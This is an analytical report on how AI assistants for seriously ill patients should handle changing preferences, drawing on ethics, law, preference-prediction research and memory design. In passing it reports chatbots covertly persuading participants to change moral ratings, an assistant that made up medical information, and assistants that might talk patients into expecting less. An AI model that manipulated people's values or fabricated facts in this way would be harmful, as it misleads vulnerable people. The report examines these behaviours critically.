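It also matters who benefits from the change. An insurer that supplies the assistant saves the cost of physiotherapy if the patient stops wanting it, and a company that sells subscriptions gains from satisfied users. A patient should know about such interests when she decides how much to trust the advice. Even an open and well-meant suggestion to expect less is bad advice if a physiotherapist could have helped her.

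### Limits on how far an assistant may change someone

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will influence people's preferences and propose limiting by how much. They compare a person's preferences at time *t* under the system's policy π with what they would be under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(*t*) = *d*(average θ at time *t* under π, average θ at time *t* under π₀)

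Here *d* is some measure of distance. A policy is acceptable only if

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(*T*) ≤ *B*

and Δ(*t*) ≤ δ_max at every *t*

*B* is a budget for total influence over the whole period, and Kanwal and Tran intend the cap δ_max to limit the speed of change.

As written, the cap does not limit speed. Suppose the cap is 0.1 and the lawyer would keep giving work a weight of 0.6 without the assistant. An assistant that lowers the weight to 0.5 in one week and holds it there never exceeds the cap. One that lowers it by 0.01 a week exceeds the cap in the eleventh week, although it changes the weight far more slowly. To limit speed, the rule would have to restrict how much the gap can change each week.

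Comparing averages can also hide the assistant's influence. If the assistant is equally likely to raise her weight on work to 0.8 or lower it to 0.4, the average is still 0.6 and Δ is zero, even though the assistant is certain to change that weight.

Developers could fix both faults, but choosing the baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. For a patient, the baseline could be life without an assistant, an assistant that only keeps her calendar, or the help of a good palliative care nurse.

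The choice of baseline matters because illness changes people anyway. Suppose the lawyer's weight on work would fall from 0.6 to 0.3 within a year without an assistant. An assistant that keeps it at 0.6 by filling her days with cases has influenced her by 0.3, although her priorities look stable. Nobody can observe how her priorities would have changed without the assistant, because she lives through that year only once. Data from other patients would give an average, but she might differ from it a great deal.

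Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline is not good enough when someone is already on a harmful course, such as addiction. Untreated depression could be a similar case among patients. An assistant that encouraged a patient who felt hopeless to see a doctor might change her wishes considerably, and a tight limit on such changes would discourage it from doing so.

Another of their constraints would protect the physiotherapy patient more directly. It forbids a system from making the beliefs that shape a person's preferences less factually accurate. An assistant that falsely persuaded her that physiotherapy was useless would break this rule, even if her preferences barely changed.

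### Do conversations with AI change what people value?

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested the effect of ordinary conversations. They asked 200 American adults to write advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether someone should take a better job in another city or stay where their partner is happy. After each dilemma, participants filled in a questionnaire about their own values. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, instructed to help them think without recommending anything. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text about it.

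Compared with the readers, those who had a conversation shifted towards personal interests and away from social ones by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale (effect sizes of 0.37 to 0.51), mainly because they gave more weight to getting ahead. After the third dilemma, which took about six minutes and involved no AI, the groups no longer differed detectably. About a third of the narrowing came from the readers, who had also drifted towards personal interests. The conversations took nearly four minutes longer than the reading, so extra time to think may explain some of the effect.

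If the lawyer's assistant discusses the large case with her and then asks how much promotion matters to her, her answer may partly reflect the discussion. Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring people's values before such a conversation or some time after it.

The effects of deliberate persuasion may last longer. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 healthy young adults rated how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9, and chatted with a chatbot for five minutes after each rating. For four of the acts, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue the rating down if it was above 5 and up if it was below. For the other four, it talked about neutral topics such as cats and dogs.

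Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, high ratings fell from 7.48 before the chat to 6.98 straight after it and 6.81 two weeks later. Low ratings, which only 26 of them had given, rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then 4.67 over the same period. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one.

The immediate effect seems real, because ratings did not change after the neutral chats. The two-week result is weaker evidence, because high and low ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people repeat them, and the chatbot always pushed in that direction. High first ratings followed by a neutral chat also fell over the two weeks, while ratings changed by persuasion held steady. The gap between them therefore narrowed, and some of the lasting change may not have been due to persuasion.

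Advice can also affect what people do without changing their values. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% said they followed its advice, but it did not improve their well-being. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the share was still 60% for severe problems and high-stakes advice. Some of the people who followed the advice would probably have done the same thing without it.

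These experiments did not select participants for serious illness. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) is closer to this report's subject because its participants stated preferences for future care over five rounds with AI agents. Their tolerance of pain was mostly stable, but their concern about cost varied more, especially after scenarios about money or dependence on others. The scenarios may have contributed more to these changes than the AI did.

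*Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of AI-Mediated Serious Illness Conversations* (Rahman, Cheriyan and colleagues, 2026) tested a voice assistant with 55 older people in an emergency department, 20 of whom qualified because of a serious illness. The assistant asked what a good day looked like and what would matter most if time became short. Forty-nine people finished the conversation and 46 found it acceptable. In one conversation, the assistant made up medical information, a serious fault when people's wishes depend on what they believe about their illness. The researchers measured whether patients felt heard, but not whether their values changed.

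*Conversational AI Phone Calls to Support Patients With Atrial Fibrillation* describes a randomised trial of automated calls to people with a heart rhythm disorder. The trial recruited only 27% of the planned participants and found no significant difference in its main outcome. In an exploratory comparison, self-rated quality of life improved over six months among patients who got the calls, but not among the others. Even if a larger trial confirmed this, the ratings alone could not show whether the calls had improved patients' health or lowered their expectations.

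## Which version of the patient should count?

Suppose that after six months the lawyer still wants quiet time at home, on good days and bad, and nobody talked her into it. Her assistant now knows what she wants. But she wanted something else for twenty years and built her life around it, so it is fair to ask whether her new priorities should simply replace the old ones.

The case for following her present values is that her present self will live through the coming weeks, and the self who put promotion first no longer exists to be disappointed. Deferring to what a competent adult now wants also stops other people from using something she once said to control her life.

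However, people sometimes want things for reasons they would reject. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to ignore whatever he said when he heard the Sirens. Some people with bipolar disorder similarly arrange in advance how they should be treated during a manic episode, and these arrangements would be worthless if present wishes always took priority. Such cases give us good reason to discount wishes that come from a passing state, but weaker reason to discount a change that has lasted.

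The case for following a patient's earlier values depends on looking at her life as a whole. People spend decades on a career or a faith, and they make sacrifices for it because they expect to see it through. If the lawyer gave up friendships for her practice, she has some reason not to drop it lightly. But her earlier self had never been seriously ill, so following those values would let a less informed version of her overrule a better informed one. Her earlier self also can't release her from a commitment, as a friend could release her from a promise.

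A third view gives authority to the values the patient would endorse on reflection. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1971 that people have desires about their desires, as when an addict craves a drug and wishes he didn't. This explains why we side with Ulysses's earlier order to keep him tied to the mast, and with a depressed patient who wishes she still cared about her work. It may not settle the lawyer's case, because she would have endorsed her ambition at forty and she endorses her love of quiet now. Isaiah Berlin also warned in 1958 that anyone who claims to know what a person's "real" self wants can use the claim to overrule what that person says. An assistant would be making such a claim if it worked out the lawyer's reflective values without asking her.

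On balance, the patient's present values should prevail while she can make her own decisions, and she should be the one to reflect on whether she stands by them. Her earlier values are a good reason to ask whether she has really given them up.

### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, which people form when they unconsciously come to think less of what they cannot have. He argued that satisfying people's wants is not enough to make a society just, because a society could do that by giving people so little that they stop wanting more.

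Elster distinguished this process from two others that look similar. In one, people deliberately train themselves to be content, and tend to think better of what they have, not worse of what they lack. In the other, they learn from trying both options. One way to recognise sour grapes is to see whether the person wants the missing option again when it returns. The fox would want the grapes again if someone brought a ladder, but not if it had tasted them and disliked them.

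By this test, if a new drug makes the lawyer well enough for court and she goes straight back, her preference for home was adaptive. That doesn't mean her AI assistant was wrong to respect the preference while she was ill. It is sensible for her to prefer home while court would exhaust her and to change her mind once it wouldn't.

Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty and the position of women. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she described Vasanti, an Indian woman who had stayed for years in an abusive marriage and saw the abuse as painful but something women had to put up with. Nussbaum concluded that governments should secure certain capabilities for everyone, such as bodily health and safety from violence, whether or not people complain of lacking them.

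In *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009) and *The Minority Body* (2016), Elizabeth Barnes objects to treating disabled people's satisfaction as a sign that they have adapted to something bad. We call a preference adaptive only if we already think the person has settled for something bad, so dismissing disabled people's satisfaction as adaptation assumes that disability is bad for them, which is the point in dispute. People could once have dismissed gay people's contentment in the same way. Barnes holds that a physical disability makes someone different but does not in itself make her worse off, although other people's treatment of her often does. The philosopher Ron Amundson similarly criticised ethicists for trusting healthy people's guesses about disabled lives over disabled people's own reports.

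Barnes's argument gives us good reason to believe patients who say they are satisfied, but it doesn't show that they have no better options. It also doesn't apply to every part of an illness, since cancer pain is hardly a mere difference. An assistant can take both sides seriously by examining a patient's options without questioning her satisfaction. A patient who is content with poor physical function should still hear that physiotherapy could improve it, and if she then declines, nobody has grounds to call her contentment sour grapes.

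### Experiences that nobody can judge beforehand

L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that ordinary methods of deciding fail for some choices. One of her examples is an offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted say it is wonderful, but they now have a vampire's tastes. Having a first child is a more familiar example. Such an experience teaches a person something she could not have learned any other way, and it can also change what she cares about. To apply standard decision theory, she would have to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, but she can't put a value on a life she can't imagine, and she doesn't know whether to use her present tastes or her future ones. Paul suggests that she ask instead whether she wants to discover what the new life is like.

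People make plans for cancer even though they don't choose it, and these plans have the same weakness. If the lawyer wrote, while healthy, that she would rather die than be bedridden, she was judging a life she had not experienced. Other patients' reports would have given her some idea of what to expect, but she could not have known from them how she would respond.

Richard Pettigrew's proposal in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) is to treat a person's past, present and future selves rather like the members of a group, and to average their values:

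value of an option = sum of (weight of each self × value of the option to that self)

Earlier we scored the lawyer's two possible weeks by her old and new priorities. Suppose she also expects that in some months she will care about home and comfort equally and no longer about work:

| Self | Week in court | Week at home |
|---|---|---|
| Past | 6.2 | 3.4 |
| Present | 3.9 | 6.5 |
| Future | 3.5 | 7.0 |

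If the past self gets a weight of 0.2, the present 0.5 and the future 0.3, the week in court scores 4.2 and the week at home 6.0. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, court scores 5.2 and home 4.7. Pettigrew leaves people considerable freedom to set the weights, although he thinks we owe something to past selves whose sacrifices we benefit from. On that view, the lawyer should give some weight to the past self who worked years of late nights, but the method doesn't determine how much.

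The average also makes sense only if a point means the same to each self, and response shift gives us reason to doubt that. If we count just the past and present selves, the average favors court when the past self has more than 48% of the weight. But suppose illness has made the lawyer more cautious with numbers, so that she now gives 2.6 points to a difference she would once have given 5.2. The past self would then need more than 65% of the weight. Her choice might also affect which future self she becomes, because taking the case could revive her ambition. An assistant can use the calculation to find out what a disagreement depends on, but shouldn't use it to make the decision.

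### Margo

Unlike the lawyer, many people with dementia eventually cannot say what they want and why. Philosophers have argued about such patients largely by discussing Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student, Andrew Firlik, visited regularly and wrote about in 1991. She seemed to enjoy her mystery novels, although her place in them jumped around at random. She liked peanut-butter-and-jelly sandwiches, and Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had known.

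In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin asked what we should do if Margo, who has Alzheimer's, had signed a document years earlier, when she was fully competent, refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness she got once she had the disease. Suppose she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

Dworkin thought treating Margo would violate her autonomy. He distinguished *experiential interests*, such as the pleasure of a sandwich, from *critical interests*, which come from a person's convictions about what makes her life good as a whole. He believed Margo could no longer form or revise such convictions, so the ones she held before were still hers. If she had thought that years of dementia would spoil her life, they would spoil it even while she enjoyed them. He allowed that we might have other reasons, such as compassion, to treat her anyway.

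Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that many people don't think of their lives as a story that needs a fitting end, and take things as they come. People who sign advance directives may also know little about dementia and expect it to be more miserable than Margo finds it, and by the time the directive applies, it is too late for them to correct the mistake. Dresser would give priority to Margo's present interests. But then people could not reliably protect themselves against a final stage of life that they consider degrading.

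In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), Agnieszka Jaworska disputed Dworkin's premise. She argued that people can still value things after they have lost the ability to see their lives as a whole. On her account, someone values a thing, rather than just wanting it, if they would think it a mistake to stop caring about it. One of her examples is Dr B, a man with Alzheimer's who was proud to help with a research project and regarded it as real work, unlike the other activities at his day centre. He still had values of his own, though he needed other people's help to act on them.

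If Jaworska is right, many patients with moderate dementia have present values that deserve the same kind of respect as the lawyer's. The dispute between Dworkin and Dresser remains for patients with severe dementia who have pleasures but no longer value anything in her sense. They disagree about whether convictions about a whole life can outweigh contentment, and better tests of memory or mood won't resolve that.

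### What the law does

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* lets adults make an advance decision to refuse a specified treatment. They can't use one to demand a treatment, as the barrister Alex Ruck Keene (2026) explains in *Advance Decisions*. Doctors follow a patient's present decision as long as she has capacity, meaning she can understand, retain and weigh the relevant information and communicate a choice. Once she loses capacity, a valid and applicable refusal has the same force as if she had made it that day, and doctors may not override it because they think treatment would be better for her.

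The refusal doesn't apply if circumstances have arisen that the patient did not anticipate and that would have affected her decision. It is not valid if she withdrew it while she had capacity, later gave someone else authority over the same treatment, or did anything else "clearly inconsistent" with its remaining her fixed decision. The official *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* use a former Jehovah's Witness as an example.

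That last exception doesn't mention capacity, so lawyers wondered whether it covered what people do after losing capacity. Christie (2019), in *Advance decisions, dementia and subsequent inconsistent behaviour*, called for greater clarity. A judge considered the question in *Re PW* (Poole, 2021). Mrs W was an 80-year-old Jehovah's Witness with Alzheimer's and a bleeding stomach tumour. In 2001 she had signed a refusal of blood "under any and all circumstances". A transfusion would allow doctors to treat the tumour, and she might then live another five to ten years.

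A geriatrician asked her whether she would accept blood if it would save her life. She said yes, if it was "clean", meaning free of disease. Half an hour later she refused, said she had made her peace with Jehovah, and repeated that she would die. The geriatrician first noted that, on balance, she had capacity to refuse. He later changed his mind because he thought her second set of answers was formulaic.

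Poole decided that she lacked capacity, that her refusal was no longer valid and that she should have the transfusion. He read the exception as also covering conduct after a person loses capacity. According to Mental Health Law Online's summary of *Re PW*, the inconsistent conduct included giving her children a power of attorney and asking the hospital to remove a do-not-resuscitate notice from her records.

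This evidence seems rather weak. A person can want doctors to restart her heart and still refuse blood, and Mrs W had specifically withheld from her children the power to decide about life-sustaining treatment. She had also kept attending Jehovah's Witness meetings until shortly before. But the judge had to decide overnight, and a mistaken transfusion would at least have left her alive. Ruck Keene nevertheless advises that an advance refusal may bind doctors even if the patient later indicates that she doesn't want it to.

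Other places have different rules. Section 166.042 of the Texas Health and Safety Code lets people revoke a directive at any time, whatever their mental state or competency. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* explains that advance care plans in Singapore are not legally binding and that doctors there consider the patient's best interests.

None of these rules would make the lawyer's old note about promotion binding, because she has capacity and the note isn't a refusal of treatment. A patient with capacity can override even a signed and witnessed refusal of blood, so the lawyer's present decision should override an undated remark in an assistant's memory.

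### Software that predicts a patient's wishes

Most people never write an advance directive, so doctors often ask relatives what an incapacitated patient would have chosen. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) draws on 16 studies in which patients answered questions about imagined illnesses and their relatives or other representatives tried to predict the answers. The predictions were right about 68% of the time. They were no better when the patient had chosen the representative or when the two had discussed the patient's wishes.

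The researchers then tried a simple rule. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that she will be able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and otherwise that she doesn't. It uses no other information about her. The researchers could compare the rule with the representatives, who knew the patients, only in some scenarios, which were probably easier than the others. In those scenarios, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the representatives in 78.4%.

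Annette Rid and David Wendler developed this into a full proposal in 2014. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes their Patient Preference Predictor, which would use large surveys to link treatment wishes to age, education, religion, personal experience and similar factors, then estimate what an incapacitated patient with similar characteristics would want. Critics objected that it would ignore the patient's own reasons. Even if 80% of women like the lawyer would refuse a breathing machine, that statistic isn't her reason for refusing one.

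*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version based on the individual patient. Developers would further train a language model on material such as a patient's emails, social media posts, health records and questionnaire answers. Doctors and relatives could then ask this "digital psychological twin" what treatment she would want, how sure she would be, and how much she would want her family involved. The proposal relies on consent where possible, and the model would advise relatives without replacing them.

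In April 2026 the team had still not completed a prototype, but other researchers have tested parts of the idea:

| Study | What made the prediction | Whose choices | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) | Statistical models using survey answers | 1,811 Swiss adults, on resuscitation | Up to 70.6% |
| Cheng and colleagues | GPT-4, given 28 of a patient's earlier choices | 50 synthetic patients, on cancer treatment | 70.5% |
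| *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* | GPT-4o, given stated values and feedback | 15 adults, on resuscitation | 74.7% |

The Swiss models did better than the participants' own partners, but to judge the 70.6% we need to know how one-sided the answers were. If 65% of people want resuscitation, a program that always predicts "yes" is right 65% of the time.

Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, built their synthetic patients from the answers of real people who had had cancer. Each question offered two treatments that differed in things like survival, side effects and cost, so guessing would be right half the time. GPT-4 was right 53% of the time when given five sample choices and 64% when given ten, and further examples helped less and less. GPT-4 was more accurate when the two treatments differed more obviously, but relatives need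 the least help in those cases.

The third study reported 86.7% agreement, but this counts every decision in which participants accepted the model's recommendation after reading its reasons. The recommendation matched their initial choices in 56 of 75 cases (74.7%). In nine others, participants had chosen the opposite, then said they would want what the model recommended. They may have learned something about themselves, or the model's reasons may have persuaded them. An incapacitated patient can't reconsider after reading the reasons, so 74.7% is the relevant figure.

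Even that result owes little to personal information. Two of the five scenarios described a fairly good outlook and three described advanced decline. A rule that always predicted "yes" to resuscitation in the first two and "no" in the other three would have matched 53 of the 75 choices. The values and feedback that participants entered therefore added three correct predictions. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models and newer ones may do better, but they should have to beat both the relatives and a simple rule like this.

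Defenders of the personalised predictor also cite a study that simulated 1,052 people from two-hour interviews. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) say that 85% accuracy would be much better than most relatives achieve. But the simulations were 85% as accurate as people were at repeating their own survey answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, the simulations got 0.85 × 0.80 = 68% right, the same as the representatives in the 2007 analysis.

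### Can a healthy person's writing represent the ill person?

A predictor trained on what the lawyer wrote before her illness can at best say what the healthy lawyer thought she would want if she became ill. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* notes this limit, and cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably. Suppose a predictor is right about the healthy person's answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time, and 30% of people reverse their answer once they are ill. If the two are independent, it matches the ill person's answer in

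0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66

or 66% of cases. Better training on the old writing could never raise this above 70%.

Earp and colleagues aim to predict what a patient wanted when she was last autonomous. The lawyer can still make her own decisions, so for her that means her current wish for quiet days. But if she wrote at a steady rate for twenty years before her diagnosis and for six months after it, only about 2% of the text dates from after the diagnosis. Developers can give recent text more weight in training, and Earp and colleagues suggest using data from a patient's last weeks or months. But that sample would be small, and the lawyer was often tired or in pain when she wrote it.

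They could also train the model on how other patients' priorities changed. This might make it more accurate on average, but the objection to the population-based predictor would apply again, because the model would attribute to the lawyer a change that other people went through.

In their 2026 paper, Earp and colleagues also clarify that the predictor should identify treatments that fit a patient's deeper values, which may not be the treatments she would have chosen. If she refused injections only because of a morbid fear of needles, for example, Earp and colleagues would not want doctors to withhold a drip once she is incapacitated. This again appeals to reflective values, and it carries the danger Berlin described. It also makes the predictor harder to test, because researchers check predictions against people's choices. When the two differ, researchers can't tell from the score whether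 the model made a mistake or identified a treatment that fits the patient's deeper values despite her fear.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a model trained on a patient's writing is unnecessary if the writing reveals her wishes, because relatives could read the relevant passages themselves. If the writing doesn't reveal them, the model will fill the gap with general patterns and present the result in her voice. Training also removes the date and setting of each remark, so a joke from ten years ago can count as much as a considered statement from last month. Marchegiani instead proposes software that searches the patient's writing and shows relatives her exact words, with their date and context.

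The dilemma is slightly oversimplified, since many faint clues could together predict a wish that no single passage states. But relatives couldn't check such a prediction, and when a patient has changed, it is essential to know when she made each statement. A search would return the lawyer's note about promotion and her remark about quiet days as two separate statements, made before and after her diagnosis. A trained model might blend them and describe her as moderately ambitious, which she was not at either time.

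### Are preferences the right target?

All these proposals assume that software serves a patient well by giving her what she prefers, and that the only difficulty is finding out what that is. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject this assumption in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that people construct their preferences from their reasons and values, often at the moment of choosing and in ways that depend on the context, so preferences are not basic facts about a person. When someone's preferences change or conflict, it is unclear what it would mean to align an AI system with those preferences.

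They also point out that people may have no common scale for the things they value. Suppose the lawyer can't decide between arguing one last case and spending a summer with her children. If she valued them equally, a slightly higher fee for the case would settle it. If she still can't decide with the higher fee, neither option is better for her, and they aren't equal either. A reward function and Pettigrew's average both have to give each option a number, so the software would rank one above the other when she has not yet made up her mind.

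Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. We expect a good human secretary to notice that the lawyer has changed, be honest with her about it and leave the decision to her. The secretary can do this without a theory of which self has authority. The lawyer's preferences still matter as evidence of what would help her, but they are not a score to maximise.

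This only partly solves the problem, because people who agree on what makes a good assistant can still disagree about Margo. The standards could also become a new way to overrule patients if professionals set them among themselves. Barnes's criticism applies here too. If only healthy people negotiate the standards, they may build in their assumption that a satisfied patient has merely settled for less.

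## What should an assistant do while it is unsure?

When a colleague invites the lawyer to join the large case, she may tell her assistant to turn it down. The assistant can do this without knowing whether her wish for quiet will last, because her request determines what happens now as long as she can make her own decisions. The uncertainty matters only when the assistant uses the request to infer what else she wants, such as when it decides what note to store, how to present the next invitation and what to do on its own initiative.

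An assistant can cause trouble by confusing a seriously ill patient's request with a lasting change in her values. If it treats each request as evidence of new values, she could miss months of invitations because she refused one on a bad afternoon. If it requires proof of a lasting change before it does what she asks, she has to argue with it about her own calendar while she is ill.

Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, a user's later instruction supersedes an earlier one that it contradicts. This rule doesn't cover whether an assistant should replace a two-year-old note about promotion when the user says "I only want quiet days at home", because that is a remark rather than an instruction.

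The lawyer can settle the matter by saying, "From now on, decline anything that involves travel." The assistant should then do so, even if it expects her to regret the decision, and could offer to remind her of the instruction in two months. This partly answers the objection that a cautious assistant is paternalistic. Doubts about whether her values have changed limit what the assistant should do unasked, but they don't entitle it to refuse her instructions.

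Some actions are hard to undo. If a patient asks the assistant to cancel next week's chemotherapy, it should first tell her if she is likely to lose her place and wait weeks for another. It could also offer to help her explain to the cancer team why she wants to stop. After that, the decision is hers. OpenAI similarly wants its models to push back politely when a request seems to go against the user's interests, but to respect the user's final decision.

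### Signs of danger or confusion

The exceptions depend on whether she is safe and able to decide, not on whether her choice is wise. Under the Mental Capacity Act, an unwise decision does not by itself show that someone lacks capacity, so leaving a career she spent twenty years building is no reason to doubt hers. But if she doesn't know what month it is, or gives opposite instructions within minutes and remembers neither, the assistant should hold off on anything irreversible and tell her that it is doing so.

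It should also urge her to get medical help at once. Sudden confusion during chemotherapy can come from an infection or a drug, and is far more urgent than her email. The assistant should respond just as urgently if she says she has taken all her morphine or intends to kill herself. If she says only that she has had enough of treatment, it should talk with her about that rather than treat it as an emergency. An assistant can't assess capacity from typed messages, but it can notice warning signs.

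In less urgent cases, the assistant should suggest talking to a clinician when a wish seems to depend on a symptom that treatment could relieve. If the lawyer has stopped seeing friends because nausea ruins her evenings, the assistant should tell her that her doctor may be able to help, whatever she decides about her friends. If she feels torn or says she doesn't feel like herself, talking to someone she trusts may help more.

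Suggesting someone to talk to is different from contacting them. OpenAI allows its models to advise a user about a difficult situation with a colleague, but not to message the colleague unprompted. In an emergency, failing to contact anyone could be dangerous, so the lawyer should choose a contact while she is well enough and tell the assistant when it may call them.

### When to switch to a new default

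A default is what the assistant does when the lawyer has given no instruction. Let *p* be the probability that her priorities have changed for good. Suppose that switching to a new default wrongly costs *A*, and that failing to switch when she has changed costs *B*. Then

expected cost of switching = (1 − *p*) × *A*

expected cost of keeping the old default = *p* × *B*

Switching is better when the first is smaller than the second, which means

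*p* > *A* / (*A* + *B*)

The assistant could keep her afternoons free and collect invitations in a weekly list instead of interrupting her with each one. If her values haven't changed, she sees some invitations a few days late, a harm we can score as 1. If they have changed and the interruptions continue, the harm is 2. Adjusting her calendar therefore does less expected harm once the probability that her values have changed exceeds 1/3. The starting probability of 0.3 is just below that threshold, but if she repeats her wish a few weeks later, it rises to 0.58.

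Suppose she has written a resignation letter and told the assistant to send it "when it's time". If the assistant sends it wrongly, she could lose her job and income, so we set *A* at 10 and leave *B* at 2, which raises the threshold to 10/12, or 0.83. The result is 0.81 after two well-spaced repetitions of her wish for quiet and 0.93 after three, so the rule seems to allow the assistant to send the letter after the third.

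The assistant shouldn't send the letter, because 0.93 is the wrong probability to use. It includes the possibility that she has only begun to use "quiet" differently, and the probability of a new priority was only 0.62. Even if she does care more about home, she may want shorter hours or a few months' leave. The assistant should ask her whether to send the letter, since her answer would almost settle the question. OpenAI likewise wants models to minimise irreversible harm from misunderstandings when they act for a user whose goals or values are unclear.

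The assistant can also look for a default that does little harm either way. It could tell her that a colleague has invited her to join a case with two days a week in court and needs an answer by Friday, without presenting the case as an opportunity or a disturbance. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants old promotional emails deleted, and the model suggests archiving them instead so that they can be recovered. Such choices reduce *A*, so the assistant can respond to a possible change sooner.

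The thresholds are only as accurate as the estimates of how bad each mistake would be, and nobody can measure that precisely. If a developer set *A* high for every change, the assistant would keep favoring people's old priorities, which would be paternalistic even if it never refused a request. The lawyer should be able to say which mistakes she minds most.

The harm a mistake does also depends on how long she has to live. Two months of unwanted interruptions are a nuisance to someone with years ahead, but could be most of the time she has left. If that raises *B* from 2 to 10, the threshold for changing the calendar falls from 0.33 to 0.09, which is low enough for a single remark to justify the change.

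### Is another question worth asking?

People who are exhausted or in pain may find even sensible questions a burden. A question is worth asking if it reduces the expected harm from a mistake by more than the burden it adds.

Suppose the assistant hasn't yet changed the calendar, the probability of a lasting change is 0.3, and it asks the lawyer again what she would like. Without asking, it would keep the old default, at an expected cost of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. As before, she repeats a lasting wish with probability 0.8 and a passing one with probability 0.25. If she repeats it, the assistant switches, and if she doesn't, it changes nothing. The expected cost is now

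0.7 × 0.25 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.295

so asking saves about 0.3. The same calculation gives these savings at other probabilities, if the assistant relied on her wish for quiet to decide about the letter too:

| Probability before asking | Saving for the calendar | Saving for the letter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.81 | 0 | 0.8 |

The zeros are cases in which neither answer would change what the assistant does. At 0.81 it has already changed the calendar, and one failure to repeat the wish wouldn't reverse that. At 0.58, even a repetition would leave the letter below its threshold. If each question places a burden of 0.2 on her, asking is worthwhile only where the table shows 0.3 or 0.8. The table values each question as if no others would follow, so it undervalues questions that help only in combination. A direct question about the letter would be much more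 informative than another one about quiet days.

Asking too often can also make the answers worse. OpenAI warns that people who have to confirm trivial actions may get into the habit of approving everything. A tired patient who types "yes" to end the conversation has told the assistant very little about what she wants. The assistant should ask when she is already dealing with the subject, preferably on one of her better days, and stop if she says she doesn't want to discuss it. The old default may then stay in place longer, but she has chosen to risk a mistake rather than discuss the subject.

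### How to record a tentative wish

The assistant needs somewhere to put a wish that it neither believes fully nor wants to forget. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, divided each stored memory into four fields. The *claim* is what the user seems to want. The *evidence* is what she said or did to support it, the *scope* is where it applies, and the *status* is whether it still holds. For the lawyer, two records might look like this:

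| Field | Earlier record | Newer record |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Promotion comes before everything else | Wants only quiet days at home |
| Evidence | Said once, two years ago, before her diagnosis | Said once, unprompted, on an afternoon when she was tired |
| Scope | Work | Invitations and calendar for the next month |
| Status | In doubt | Tentative; ask again on a better day in four weeks |

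The labels "in doubt" and "tentative" are additions to those used by Lu and colleagues, which are *active*, *superseded* (a newer preference has replaced it) and *retracted* (the user has asked the assistant to stop using it). In their training examples of changed preferences, the records gave the latest statement as evidence and "always" as the scope, and marked the new preference as replacing the old one. That suits someone who has changed their mind for good, but a model that overapplied the pattern could record a wish from one bad afternoon as a permanent preference. Developers would need to add examples of wishes that faded.

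In HabitusMem, one language model reads the user's history and current request and writes the relevant records, which a second model uses to reply. The first model rewrites these records from the original history whenever the history or request changes, so an early misreading need not persist. Lu and colleagues tested two models in the second role on multiple-choice questions about simulated users. The models got 53.7% and 48.4% right, compared with 48.9% and 43.8% using the best competing memory systems. Giving them the full history raised their scores to 56.9% and 52.7%, but required about 62 times as much text.

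Most of the improvement came from training the system to choose what to record with the current request in mind. Removing the evidence, scope and status fields lowered the scores by only 1.3 and 1.9 points.

Smaller tests on ten topics showed that a correct record doesn't guarantee a correct reply. When a newer preference had replaced an older one, both models answered correctly in nine of ten cases. When the user had withdrawn a preference, the records included the withdrawal in all ten cases, but one model answered correctly in only one case and the other in only two. Some preferences held only when the user's partner was present, but one model also applied them to eight of ten questions about being alone.

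So if the lawyer asks her assistant to stop bringing up promotion, it may record the request and still bring it up. A model could also fail to apply a limit such as "for the next month". Developers can enforce some limits without relying on the model, since ordinary software can withhold a record once its review date has passed.

### What developers tell users about memory

The evidence field makes such a record useful but also sensitive, because it may reveal that the user is ill or depressed. Her protection comes mostly from the product's memory settings. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the specification covers the model, whereas memory is a feature of the surrounding product.

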